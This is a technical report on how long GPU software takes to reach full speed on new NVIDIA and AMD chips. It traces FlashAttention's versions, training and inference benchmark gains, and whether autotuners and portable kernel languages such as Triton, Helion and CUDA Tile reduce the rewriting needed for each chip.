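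To relieve the exponential unit, version 4 calculates some of the exponentials in software, on the units that do ordinary multiplication and addition. It splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For example, 2^−1.5 is 2^−2 × 2^0.5. Computers store such numbers with a separate field for the power of two, so the first factor only requires changing that field. For the second, the kernel uses a polynomial:

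2^x ≈ 1 + 0.6951x + 0.2276x² + 0.0771x³, for x between 0 and 1

For x = 0.5 this gives 1.41409, while the exact value is 1.41421. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit. But the kernel then rounds the result to 16 bits, and the rounding error is more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's. After rounding, the two methods agree to within one unit in the last digit for 99% of inputs.

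The software method needs extra registers, so the kernel uses it for only 10–25% of the entries in each row. At 25%, the special unit's work falls from 1,024 cycles to 768, which restores some of the slack.

Version 4 also changes the running softmax slightly. It rescales the old results only when the maximum rises by more than 8 (counted in powers of 2), and otherwise keeps using the old maximum. According to Dao, this skips 90% of the rescaling. In the earlier example, the maximum rose from 3 to 4, so version 4 would keep using 3. The sum would be 1.25 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.75 and the unfinished output 22.5 + 60 + 20 = 102.5, and 102.5 ÷ 3.75 is again 27.3.

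On Blackwell, two blocks of threads can carry out one multiplication together, so each loads only half of one of the matrices. In the backward pass, this reduces the shared-memory time from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, about 5% more than the matrix multiplications take.

One improvement, starting the longest tiles first, doesn't depend on the chip. When a model generates text, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so tiles near the end of the text take longer. Versions 3 and 4 both use this scheduling rule, which dates from the 1960s. In a small example of Dao's with three processors, it cuts the time from nine steps to seven. Zadouri and colleagues measured a gain of 4–8% for ordinary attention on an H200, a Hopper chip.

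### How version 4 compares with cuDNN and Triton

On the B200, version 4 ran at up to 1,613 TFLOPS, or 71% of peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library for neural-network operations, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel that used Blackwell's instructions.

The lead over cuDNN did not last. Zadouri and colleagues worked with the cuDNN team to add some of their techniques to the library, and by the time the paper appeared, the newest cuDNN was about as fast. NVIDIA had its own code, so it took only the ideas from FlashAttention.

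The gap to Triton matters to researchers who design new kinds of attention. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* covers FlexAttention, a tool that generates kernels for such designs. On Hopper, its Triton version started at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed and later slipped to 60%, although both had improved. On Blackwell the gap became much wider, because the Triton kernel could not divide work among threads in the way the chip needs. Switching to FlashAttention-4 as a base made the forward pass for standard attention 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast on the GB200. The switch also brought larger tiles, so the smallest block of scores that a user can tell the kernel to skip grew from 128 by 128 to 256 by 128.

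Parts of version 4 may soon be unnecessary. Zadouri and colleagues note that the B300 and GB300, the 2025 revision of Blackwell, calculate 32 exponentials per cycle instead of 16. The exponentials for the example tile then take 512 cycles. If the matrix work still takes 1,024, the ratio between the two is the same as on Hopper, and calculating exponentials in software would help much less. Since the share calculated in software is a setting, engineers can lower it without rewriting the kernel.

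Narrower number formats have the opposite effect, because they speed up the matrix work but not the exponentials. If 4-bit tensor cores did the matrix work four times as fast, it would take 256 cycles, and the exponentials would take twice as long as that even on the GB300. Hu (2026) found in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* that Blackwell's 4-bit tensor cores do not automatically speed up attention, because converting the softmax results then takes most of the time. PyTorch's *Low Precision Flash Attention 4* described another low-precision version in September 2026. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published advice on 4-bit attention for its RTX Blackwell chips, a different line from the data-centre chips that version 4 targets.

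### How far the kernels trailed the chips

| Version | Target chip | Chip introduced | Paper | Reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100 | 2020 | May 2022 | 25–40% (reported in July 2023) |
| 2 | A100 | 2020 | July 2023 | 50–73% |
| 3 | H100 | 2022 | July 2024 | up to 75% |
| 4 | B200 | 2024 | March 2026 | up to 71% |

The papers for versions 3 and 4 each came out about two years after NVIDIA introduced the chip that version was written for. Customers waited less than that for a tuned kernel, because they received the chips some time after the introduction.

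A paper's date can also be misleading, because the code may be released months later or earlier. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) reports that the production-ready library for version 3 took another eight months after the paper, which puts it around March 2025, after NVIDIA had introduced Blackwell. According to the announcement post *FlashAttention-4*, the developers released the initial code for version 4 eight months before the post, so around July 2025. They showed early results at the Hot Chips conference that August, according to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*.

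The B200 therefore had its first public FlashAttention-4 code within perhaps a year and a half, but that code was not yet a finished library. When FlexAttention adopted FlashAttention-4, users still needed a development build of PyTorch, and the PyTorch team warned them to expect breaking changes.

In the meantime, B200 owners could get fast attention from cuDNN, which supported the chip early. They could also run version 2, which uses no instructions that NVIDIA has removed, but it was slow. In the backward pass, version 3 was 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast as version 2 on the H100, and version 4 is about four times as fast as version 2 on Blackwell, so version 2 has fallen further behind.

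### What survived

The part that survived seems to add more speed than the retuning, at least on the H100. Shah and colleagues found that version 3 was up to 3 to 16 times as fast as standard attention there, depending on the setting, but at most twice as fast as version 2. This suggests that version 2, which was written for the previous chip, was already about eight times as fast as standard attention in the most favourable settings. The estimate is rough because the two ranges may come from different settings, and version 2 also includes plenty of its own tuning.

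Moving to another manufacturer's chip also took a lot of rewriting. Ringlein and colleagues compared the FlashAttention library with AMD's version for its MI250 and counted about 28,000 changed lines, or 40% of the original code.

The table shows the main parts of the kernel on each of the three NVIDIA chips. The first two rows describe the algorithm. Most of the others describe choices the developers had to revisit when the hardware changed.

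| Part of the kernel | A100 (versions 1 and 2) | H100 (version 3) | B200 (version 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in tiles, never storing all the scores | yes | yes | yes | survived |
| Running softmax | yes | yes | yes, skipping small rescalings | survived with small changes |
| Matrix instruction | older instructions | WGMMA | tcgen05 | replaced twice |
| Loading of tiles | by all threads | by TMA | by TMA | replaced once |
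| Place of the running totals | registers | registers | tensor memory | replaced once |
| Pipeline | little explicit overlap | loading and calculating threads, with groups taking turns | separate groups for softmax, rescaling and driving the tensor cores | rebuilt twice; taking turns survived as an idea |
| Tile sizes | blocks 64 or 128 on a side | 64 by 128 per matrix instruction | 128 by 128 per matrix instruction | enlarged |
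| Exponentials | special unit | special unit, overlapped with matrix work | special unit and software | changed for the B200 |
| Programming language | C++ | C++ | Python-based CuTe-DSL | replaced once |

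## How long does a new chip take to reach full speed?

The catch-up delay is the time from a chip's deployment until its software stops improving quickly. For the H100, it was probably one to two years. Blackwell's software was still improving quickly in the summer of 2026, so the length of its delay is still unknown.

The two-year gaps between chips and attention papers only partly show how long a chip takes to reach full speed, because a model also needs many other kernels and software that moves data between chips. Comparing speeds on the same chips and model, with only the software changed, is a better guide. Several such comparisons exist, but none covers the whole period from a chip's first deployment until its speed stops improving rapidly.

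### The H100 during 2024

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) has the best series of measurements for training. Patel and Nishball trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's training software, keeping the batch size and text length the same.

| GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s | January 2024 | December 2024 | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
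| MFU at 16 bits | 34% | 54% | about 1.6× |
| MFU in FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | about 1.3× |

The FP8 percentages are lower because the H100's peak rate is twice as high in that format. Throughput per chip rose from about 337 TFLOPS to 535 in 16-bit training, and from 584 to 782 in FP8 training. At an assumed $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of FP8 training fell from 72 cents per million tokens to 54.

Patel and Nishball credit much of the gain to NVIDIA's library engineers, who wrote better kernels around Hopper's WGMMA instruction and changed the communication software to use fewer of the chip's processors. The same year these kernels came out, NVIDIA introduced Blackwell, which can't run them.

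The series starts about a year after mass deployment of the H100 began. It misses the period when the software was least finished, so 34% is not the speed that the first customers got, and the full gain since deployment was probably larger than 1.6×. (The dating is loose. Elsewhere Patel and Nishball count 23 months from mass deployment to April 2025, which would put January 2024 only eight months in.)

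The only evidence of when the H100's rapid improvement ended comes from a different model, Llama 3 8B, which trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024. If other models followed the same pattern, the rapid improvement ended by late 2024, at most 18 to 22 months after mass deployment, depending on which start date is right. But Llama 3 8B is much smaller than GPT-3 175B and needs far less communication between chips, so it had less to gain from some of the same optimizations. Software for large models may have kept improving for longer.

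The benchmarks also ran under favourable conditions, on NVIDIA's own cluster with NVIDIA's own training framework, which usually has speedups that PyTorch still lacks. Meta reported an MFU of 41% for training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. In the benchmarks, the same model reached about 54% on up to 2,304 H100s, with the work divided in a similar way. The larger cluster may explain part of the difference, but Meta probably also trained on less finished software.

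### Blackwell in training

In August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Patel and Nishball wrote that even the most advanced operators could not yet do it. One reason was unfinished software, and another was the copper backplane that connects the GPUs. The backplane kept failing even after long testing, and the tools for finding the faults were poor. Better kernels can't fix a faulty connection, so part of the delay had nothing to do with tuning. The delay was expensive because a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to be at least that much faster to pay off.

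Patel and Nishball thought the GB200 had started slightly more slowly than earlier generations, and they expected much better software by the end of the year. By June 2026, NVIDIA listed a benchmark run in which 8,192 GB200s trained Llama 3.1 405B to a set quality in seven minutes. Such a short run is little evidence of whether the racks can run reliably for weeks.

The GB300 has been measured three times on the same task, pre-training the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 with NVIDIA's Megatron Core software. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives 1,088 TFLOPS per GPU for November 2025. NVIDIA's own figures are 1,298 for about March 2026 and 1,648 for June, which is 1.5 times the November speed on unchanged hardware. If the three runs are comparable, the improvement accelerated, from 19% in the first four months to 27% in the next three.

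NVIDIA also published the main sources of the second rise:

- Recording a whole training step as one unit and fusing kernels added more than 8%. Normally the CPU launches each kernel. In a mixture of experts it also had to wait to learn how many tokens each expert would receive. The new kernels read those numbers directly from GPU memory.
- Better overlap between communication and arithmetic added 8%.
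- Faster software for sending tokens to experts added 5%.
- A more even division of the model's layers among groups of GPUs added 4%.

These gains multiply to 1.27×, which matches the whole rise from 1,298 to 1,648. The match is partly luck, since NVIDIA also moved attention to 8-bit numbers and gives no figure for that. A large speedup in one kernel may add little to overall training speed. The kernels that choose the experts became five times as fast, but all the work on sending tokens to experts, including that speedup, made training 5% faster. The gain from an optimization also depends heavily on the model. The first item on the list gave a speedup of about 8% on DeepSeek-V3 and 93% on the much smaller gpt-oss-20B.

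The GB300 was probably not close to its limit in June, because its speed had just risen by 27% in three months. However, it was already using about as much of its peak as the H100, which reached 39.5% in FP8 at the end of 2024. The GB300's 1,648 TFLOPS was 37% of a rough 8-bit peak of 4,500 TFLOPS, estimated by doubling the B200's 16-bit peak.

Customers who used other frameworks were further behind. On the same GB300 hardware, PyTorch's TorchTitan went from 199 TFLOPS per GPU to 1,197, and Google's JAX became nearly ten times as fast in about six months. NVIDIA gives JAX's final speed as 1,025 TFLOPS, still below Megatron Core's November speed, so the gain mostly brought JAX up to speeds that other software had already reached on the chip.

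NVIDIA also compares the GB300's 1,648 TFLOPS with an earlier GB200 result of 606 and calls this a threefold gain in one generation. The two results differ in both chip and software. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the GB300 trained at most 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale, so newer software probably accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

### Blackwell in inference

Reported gains are much larger for inference, which means running a finished model. Many come from MLPerf, a benchmark suite that the industry consortium MLCommons runs in rounds several months apart. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* explains that the training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and that the inference tests measure how much output a system produces under prescribed conditions. Companies submit their own results, so they choose which chips to enter and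 how much effort to put into each test.

The GB300 first appeared in September 2025. NVIDIA compares those results with the next round, published in April 2026:

| GB300, tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

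In the offline test, the system gets all requests at once and can process them in any order. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer each one promptly. DeepSeek-R1's server result rose from half of its offline result to 82% of it, so much of the 2.77× gain came from narrowing that gap. NVIDIA credits faster and fewer kernels, and better balancing of requests among GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B gained less, perhaps because it was almost two years old and engineers had already spent a long time on it.

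NVIDIA reports that throughput per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB200 rose by up to 2.8× between October 2025 and January 2026. Part of the gain came from low-level kernel work, and the rest came from shorter waits between kernels and from communication that skips an intermediate copy of the data. Digital Citizen reports a fourfold gain per megawatt on the same chip and model over a few months. To achieve it, NVIDIA simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million GPU-hours on tests, the equivalent of 160 GPUs running for a year.

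### The choice of operating point

InferenceX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, runs continuously instead of in rounds, on a fleet of more than 1,000 chips from NVIDIA and AMD (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). The settings mostly follow the public recipes for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, so the results are close to what a customer would get. AgentX, a newer part of the benchmark, replays long sessions of coding agents. Developers have used it to guide more than 70 changes to public serving software. Most of those changes should help real users too, but scores on AgentX may rise faster than performance on other work.

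InferenceX reports a curve for each system because a server can trade total output for speed per user. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising each user's speed from about 25 tokens per second to 260 cut total output from 5,900 tokens per second per GPU to 200. A claim that a chip became "three times as fast" therefore depends on where on the curve the comparison was made.

The GB200 shows how much this matters. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin's cost per token with two results for the GB200, one from 2025 and one from July 2026. Dividing one comparison by the other gives a rough estimate of what the newer software did for the GB200:

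| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | GB200 cost relative to Rubin, 2025 software | GB200 cost relative to Rubin, July 2026 software | Implied software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 100 | a little over 2× | about 1.5× | about 1.4× |
| 150 | nearly 8× | between 1.5× and 3× | about 2.7–5× |
| 200 | 5× | 3× | about 1.7× |

CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis measured the later ones, so small differences in method may affect the last column. The middle row shows the speed NVIDIA highlighted in its own chart. The gain was much smaller at low speeds per user.

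Other large gains reported for Blackwell also apply to a single operating point. NVIDIA reported that the cost of running gpt-oss-120b at 100 tokens per second per user fell from 11 cents per million tokens to 2 in two months. DataCenterNews cites an NVIDIA figure of up to a 5× improvement in four months for low-latency use of the GB200.

### Low starting points

AMD's MI355X had the most dramatic reported gain, 11-fold in under 19 days on the model MiniMax M3, but it started from a very low level. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* called AMD's software performance on this model "horrible", especially with long inputs, and blamed AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single exchanges. An 11-fold gain would take a chip from 5% of its potential speed to 55%, while a chip that starts at 34%, as the H100 did in January 2024, has room for less than a threefold gain.

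A slower rise on the same chip is easier to explain. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, the MI355X's best throughput on the model Qwen3.5 rose from 1,300 tokens per second per GPU in February 2026 to 6,400 in May. Engineers added new AMD kernels in three steps and spread each copy of the model over two or four GPUs instead of eight. The second change is a system-wide setting and needs no new kernel.

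Both gains were for a new model running on an existing chip, the MI355X, which AMD had introduced in 2025. An operator who switches to a new model may have to wait again for full speed, even if the software already runs older models well on the same hardware.

Sometimes the limit is software other than the kernels. In a second post titled *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than the GB200 and GB300 racks, because the program that assigns requests to GPUs could not keep up on the racks.

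Whose software produced the result also matters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's chips beat the GB300 on performance per dollar over part of the curve for Kimi K3. AMD's chips ran the company's own serving program, ATOM, while the GB300 ran vLLM. Customers who use vLLM on AMD's chips won't get ATOM's improvements until someone adds them to vLLM.

### The shape of the curve

Converting the gains to average monthly rates makes them easier to compare, although the workloads differ.

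| Chip and workload | Period | Total gain | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, Qwen3.5 inference | Feb–May 2026 | 4.9× | about 70% |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 inference | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | up to 2.8× | up to 41% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 server | six months to the April 2026 round | 2.77× | 19% |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B offline | six months to the April 2026 round | 1.21× | 3% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 training | Mar–Jun 2026 | 1.27× | 8% |
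| H100, GPT-3 training at 16 bits | Jan–Dec 2024 | 1.6× | 4% |
| H100, Llama 3 8B training | Nov 2024–Apr 2025 | slight | near zero |

The evidence fits a pattern in which speed rises quickly at first and then levels off. Speed improved fastest where the software started far below what the chip could do, and slowest for an older chip or an older model. But only the H100 shows anything like a plateau, and only when results for two different models are combined. The GB300's training speed rose faster in the spring of 2026 than it had over the winter. In inference, NVIDIA reports gains of up to 1.6× between the April and September rounds of MLPerf, a year after the GB300's debut. That is less than the 2.77× gain in the previous round, though the two figures may come from different tests.

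Speed also rises in steps, as engineers add a new kernel or change how they divide a model among GPUs, so a smooth curve would be misleading. A new model, number format or style of use can then open another gap between actual and full speed. Each combination of chip and workload therefore has its own delay, and a chip can be near its limit on Llama but still far below it on a model released last month.

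### Rubin's first months

vLLM (2026) could run models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax on Rubin from the start, because Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels. By October 9, vLLM also had versions of its main kernels tuned for Rubin and had begun to place mixture-of-experts weights so that each processor reads from the nearest memory.

The first speed comparisons for Rubin vary widely. In July, CoreWeave's tests on a pre-production rack put its output per megawatt at about twice the GB300's at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and at 5.4 times the GB300's at 300. Ibarra and colleagues note that the second ratio is inflated because the GB300 can barely serve anyone at that speed. A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported NVIDIA's own measurement of up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agentic work. The MLPerf inference round in September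 showed at most a 3.7× ratio in throughput. vLLM reports 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on AgentX, which exceeds the increases it lists in 4-bit arithmetic (5×) and memory bandwidth (2.4×). All of these ratios compare Rubin with another chip, so they don't measure how much Rubin's software has improved.

The range is narrower for training. In the MLPerf results of November 16, NVIDIA (2026) lists Rubin at 1.4 to 2 times the GB300's performance per GPU on seven tests. On 1,024 GPUs, Rubin completed the DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark in 4.14 minutes and the GB300 in 8.03 minutes. NVIDIA calls Rubin's software "already highly mature", but newer software made Rubin faster on three of the tests in reruns that MLCommons has not verified. Koparkar (2026) promised the same day in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that performance would keep rising.

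The hardware seems to leave room for that. Rubin has 2.75 times the GB300's memory bandwidth and twice the bandwidth between GPUs, while the typical training gain is about 1.5×. Software may not be able to close all of that gap, since 16-bit arithmetic improved by less than a factor of two. Some of the work on Rubin's software began before customers had the chip. The developers of vLLM, for example, started when NVIDIA announced the system. Measuring the delay from deployment omits that early work, so Rubin's software may seem to have caught up faster than it did.

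## Do tuning programs and portable languages end the rewriting?

Engineers spend much of the catch-up delay fitting kernels to the new chip, and researchers have been automating parts of that work since the 1990s. Tuning programs do well when the new chip differs from the old one mainly in sizes and speeds. When the new chip requires a new instruction or a different pipeline, someone still has to write the code for it, though with a portable language that person may be a compiler engineer rather than the kernel's developer.

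### ATLAS

In the 1990s, scientific programs did linear algebra by calling a standard set of routines, the BLAS, and computer makers supplied hand-optimized versions. Whaley and Dongarra (1998), in *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software*, described these versions as expensive and tedious to produce. Companies made them only where the market was large enough, and Linux machines with Pentium processors still had no efficient matrix multiplication.

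Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000) wrote in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* that hand-tuning took many months of expert work, and that a chip was "generally well on its way towards obsolescence" by the time it had highly optimized code. They called this a fact of the computing industry but gave no dates or measurements. The H100's history looks similar, though, since many of its better kernels arrived in 2024, the year NVIDIA introduced Blackwell.

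Their alternative, ATLAS, generated many versions of a matrix multiplication in C, timed them on the user's own machine and kept the fastest. During installation, it worked through these steps:

1. Find the size of the fastest cache by reading smaller and smaller stretches of memory and looking for the biggest jump in speed. (It tried only powers of two, so it would probably take a 48-kilobyte cache for a 32-kilobyte one.)
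2. Test whether the processor multiplies and adds in one instruction or two, how long each result takes to arrive, and roughly how many registers are available.
3. Generate code for the block shapes that fit these limits and time each one.
4. Vary the other settings around the best shape, such as the block size for the cache, and time those too.

The number of registers limits how large a block of the result the processor can work on at once. A block with m rows and n columns needs m × n registers for the running totals and m + n for the inputs. With 16 registers, the best block is 3 by 3, which does 9 multiplications for every 6 numbers loaded. With 32 registers, it is 5 by 4, which does 20 multiplications for every 9 numbers loaded, or nearly 50% more arithmetic per load.

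The first version of the gcc compiler for Sun's UltraSparc could use only 16 of the chip's 32 registers, so the best code ATLAS found used about 16. When a later gcc could use all 32, ATLAS found faster code that used the extra ones. Whaley and colleagues point out that engineers tuning by hand would have had to develop two libraries. ATLAS took one to two hours per number format, and in the 1998 tests it matched or beat the vendor's matrix multiplication in almost every case.

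ATLAS could choose only among the kinds of code its generator produced. It assumed a decent C compiler and a memory with caches, and it fitted its blocks to at most two levels of cache, even on chips with three. It could use either a combined multiply-add instruction or separate multiply and add instructions. A tensor core works on whole small matrices, so ATLAS could not have found code that used one, however long it searched.

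### How an autotuner works

Current autotuners follow much the same procedure. An engineer writes a template, which is a kernel with some numbers left open, and lists the values to try. Suppose a template for matrix multiplication leaves open the height and width of the tile (four values each), the depth of the slices (three), the number of slices to hold in shared memory (four) and the number of threads (two). That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 384 versions. The autotuner discards those that need more shared memory than the chip has, compiles the others, runs each one several times and stores the fastest. It has to repeat this for other matrix sizes.

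Compiling and running every version is slow, so some autotuners add a learned cost model, which predicts a version's speed from features of its code, such as how many bytes it moves. The autotuner measures a first batch of versions, trains the model on the results and uses it to rank a much larger number of untried versions. It then runs only the most promising ones and retrains the model on the new measurements.

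TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, can tune kernels this way. At first, its users had to write the templates. Ansor, which followed in 2020, builds them from general rules, such as splitting a loop into tiles or merging one operation into the next. It fills in the numbers at random, then alters and recombines the best versions, using a cost model to rank the results. It can search far more versions than a handwritten template allows, but people still had to write the rules. Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026) note in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* that systems like TVM have produced strong research results but have not displaced hand-optimized kernels in the software that serves models.

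When a template written for the A100 is tuned for an H100, an autotuner can enlarge the tiles and hold four pairs of slices in shared memory instead of three. It can't switch the template to TMA or WGMMA, because the template has no setting for either. It also can't assign some threads to load data and others to calculate, as FlashAttention-3 does, unless somebody has added that option.

An autotuner can make good use of an option once it exists. Helion, a kernel language from PyTorch's developers, has two pipelines for attention on Google's TPU v7. One loads the keys and values tile by tile, and the other loads all of them into on-chip memory at the start. For texts of about 8,000 tokens, PyTorch's *Helion on TPU* gives speeds of 653 TFLOPS for the first and 892 for the second. At 32,000 tokens, the second runs out of memory and the first reaches 695. The autotuner picks the better pipeline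 for each length, but engineers had to build both into the compiler.

### One attention kernel on two makers' GPUs

In Triton, the programmer writes Python code for what happens to one tile. The compiler decides how to spread the tile over threads, what to keep in shared memory and when threads have to wait for one another. The programmer can leave tile sizes and similar numbers for an autotuner to choose.

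Ringlein and colleagues used Triton to test whether one attention kernel could be fast on GPUs from two manufacturers. They ran the same 1,100 lines of code on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI250, using the dimensions of Llama 3 8B and batches of mixed-length texts. The autotuner ran for up to 24 hours on each GPU and spent about 80% of its time compiling. For comparison, they ran the FlashAttention library (69,000 lines) on the A100 and AMD's version (52,000 lines) on the MI250.

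The Triton kernel ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the specialized library. When the researchers ran it on each GPU with the best settings for the other, it lost at least 20% of its speed, and in the worst case it ran on the A100 at 7% of its tuned speed. With some settings, it did not run at all. The same code therefore worked on both chips but needed different settings for each, which is the situation that suits an autotuner best.

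They found a different problem with RMS norm, a simpler operation that rescales the numbers passing through a model. On the A100, the tuned Triton kernel usually reached 91–98% of the speed of a handwritten CUDA kernel, but only 60–90% on small workloads. It was slower because Triton's compiler missed some optimizations for 16-bit numbers, which the autotuner could not fix. On the MI250, the Triton kernel was more than 20% faster on average than the CUDA kernel, which a conversion tool had translated for AMD.

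This was a fairly easy test of portability because the A100 was five years old by then and lacks the Hopper features that FlashAttention-2 leaves unused on an H100.

*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) compared an attention kernel written only in Triton with FlashAttention-3 on the next GPU, the H100. With the first version of the Triton kernel, Llama 3.1 8B ran at 19.7% of its speed with FlashAttention-3, and with the last version at 98.6–105.9%. Most of that gain came from restructuring the kernel by hand. For example, the researchers grouped query heads that share the same keys, so the kernel loads those keys only once. They also divided the keys of a long text among several processors, which more than halved the total time for the longest outputs.

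Matching FlashAttention-3 is impressive, but the test only measured text generation for a single user. Reading from memory usually limits the speed of that task, so Hopper's faster matrix instructions probably made little difference.

Autotuning also caused trouble inside a running server. Triton's built-in autotuner starts again for each new combination of sizes, so tuning for a request of 32 tokens would not cover one of 33. Ringlein and colleagues therefore tuned the kernel in advance and reduced the results to a few if-else rules, which cut the kernel's running time on short prompts by a factor of up to 9.8 on the H100. Their published rules for choosing tile sizes check whether the GPU comes from NVIDIA or AMD, so even this portable kernel contains a little chip-specific code.

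Developers usually optimize Triton kernels by hand for one GPU. In their earlier study, Ringlein and colleagues found that only 16 of the 131 Triton kernels in three popular code collections, including vLLM and SGLang, used autotuning.

### Languages that hide the chip

Triton is appealing for future chips because a kernel's source can stay the same. Engineers update the compiler for the new chip, and users recompile and retune. Helion hides more of the hardware detail. Its users write code close to ordinary PyTorch, which the compiler turns into Triton for GPUs or into Pallas, Google's kernel language, for TPUs. The PyTorch project presents Helion as a way to maintain one set of kernels for both.

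NVIDIA introduced its own language of this kind, CUDA Tile, in late 2025. The programmer describes operations on tiles, and the compiler handles threads, registers, shared memory, and the use of tensor cores and TMA. It is meant to reduce the work each new GPU generation causes. When Yadav and colleagues tested CUDA Tile in early 2026, it ran on Blackwell but not on Hopper, so a company with both kinds of GPU could not yet use it on all of them.

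They measured 16-bit multiplications of square matrices in four sizes, from 4,096 to 16,384 on a side. The table gives each method's speed as a share of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation version of Blackwell.

| Method | Lines of code | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 53 | 76–98% | 62–70% | 92–101% |
| CUDA Tile | 22 | – | 52–63% | 69–79% |
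| Handwritten CUDA with an older tensor-core interface | 123 | 21–26% | 12–13% | 47–51% |

The Triton code was the same on all three GPUs, with an autotuner choosing among 18 configurations. It ran 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast on the B200 as on the H100, while NVIDIA's cuBLAS library ran 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast. Triton users got most of the new chip's improvement without rewriting anything, but they fell further behind cuBLAS. The handwritten kernel did much worse, so portable code can be a better choice than old CUDA code that nobody updates.

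Triton's largest gap was on the B200, the only one of the three GPUs with tcgen05 and tensor memory. This may be because the compiler did not yet make full use of Blackwell's new design, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

CUDA Tile did better on attention. A 60-line kernel reached 1,007 TFLOPS on the B200, 2.5 times the speed of FlashAttention-2, but that is a weak baseline because FlashAttention-2 dates from the A100 era. In a different test, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 TFLOPS on the same chip. The same CUDA Tile kernel ran at 53% of FlashAttention-2's speed on the RTX PRO 6000, so hiding the hardware from the programmer did not give similar results even on two Blackwell chips.

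Helion's results on the TPU are also uneven. PyTorch compared it with XLA, the TPU's standard compiler, on 16 kernels and found it 1.12 times as fast on average. Helion was 4.5 times as fast on attention, and without attention its average lead falls to about 2%. XLA was faster on seven of the 16 kernels.

### Red Hat's benchmark and Modular's port

Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares several ways of producing kernels on four unnamed GPUs from different vendors, two for consumers and two for data centres. The tests covered matrix multiplication, layer normalization (another rescaling operation) and a matrix multiplication combined with a simple function called GELU. The methods included Triton kernels adapted from tutorials, Helion, PyTorch's built-in compiler TorchInductor, and kernels from two AI tools.

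TorchInductor was the most dependable and needed the least work. Helion was often as fast or faster, and on one data-centre GPU its layer normalization beat Triton's by about 60%. But on one consumer GPU, Helion's combined kernel reached only 27 TFLOPS, while the other methods exceeded 150. Helion's autotuner could take more than 15 minutes for one kernel and one matrix size, and the full set of tests took several hours. The AI-written kernels generally ran 20–50% slower than the autotuned ones on matrix multiplication, though they won a few of the other tests.

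Red Hat chose tutorial kernels as the baseline because most engineers start with them. That makes the benchmark useful for choosing a first tool, but it can't show how much speed engineers lose by writing portable code. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with the vendors' best libraries, or at least the names of the GPUs, so that readers could compare the results with the chips' peak rates.

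Modular sells software for running models on different makers' chips. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how two Modular engineers prepared a demonstration on AMD's MI355X in 14 days, without overtime. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Modular first got access to the chip on September 1, but its engineers had already checked the machine code that their compiler would produce for it. Modular's serving program ran on the first day without changes.

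The most informative figures are for one matrix multiplication, 8,192 on a side:

| Kernel on the MI355X | TFLOPS | Share of AMD's library speed |
|---|---|---|
| Modular's existing kernel | 1,202 | 77% |
| AMD's hipBLASLt library | 1,561 | 100% |
| Modular's kernel after about a day of changes | 1,611 | 103% |

The MI355X has 160 kilobytes of shared memory, up from 64 in its predecessor, and its tensor cores can work on larger blocks. Modular's engineers widened the range of tile sizes and adjusted them to the larger memory. They also changed the loading code to use a new feature that transposes data as it is loaded from main memory. They spent much of the following days extending the result to other matrix shapes and improving the rules for choosing settings. By the end, Modular's software ran some workloads up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's version of vLLM, partly because of improvements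 outside the kernels.

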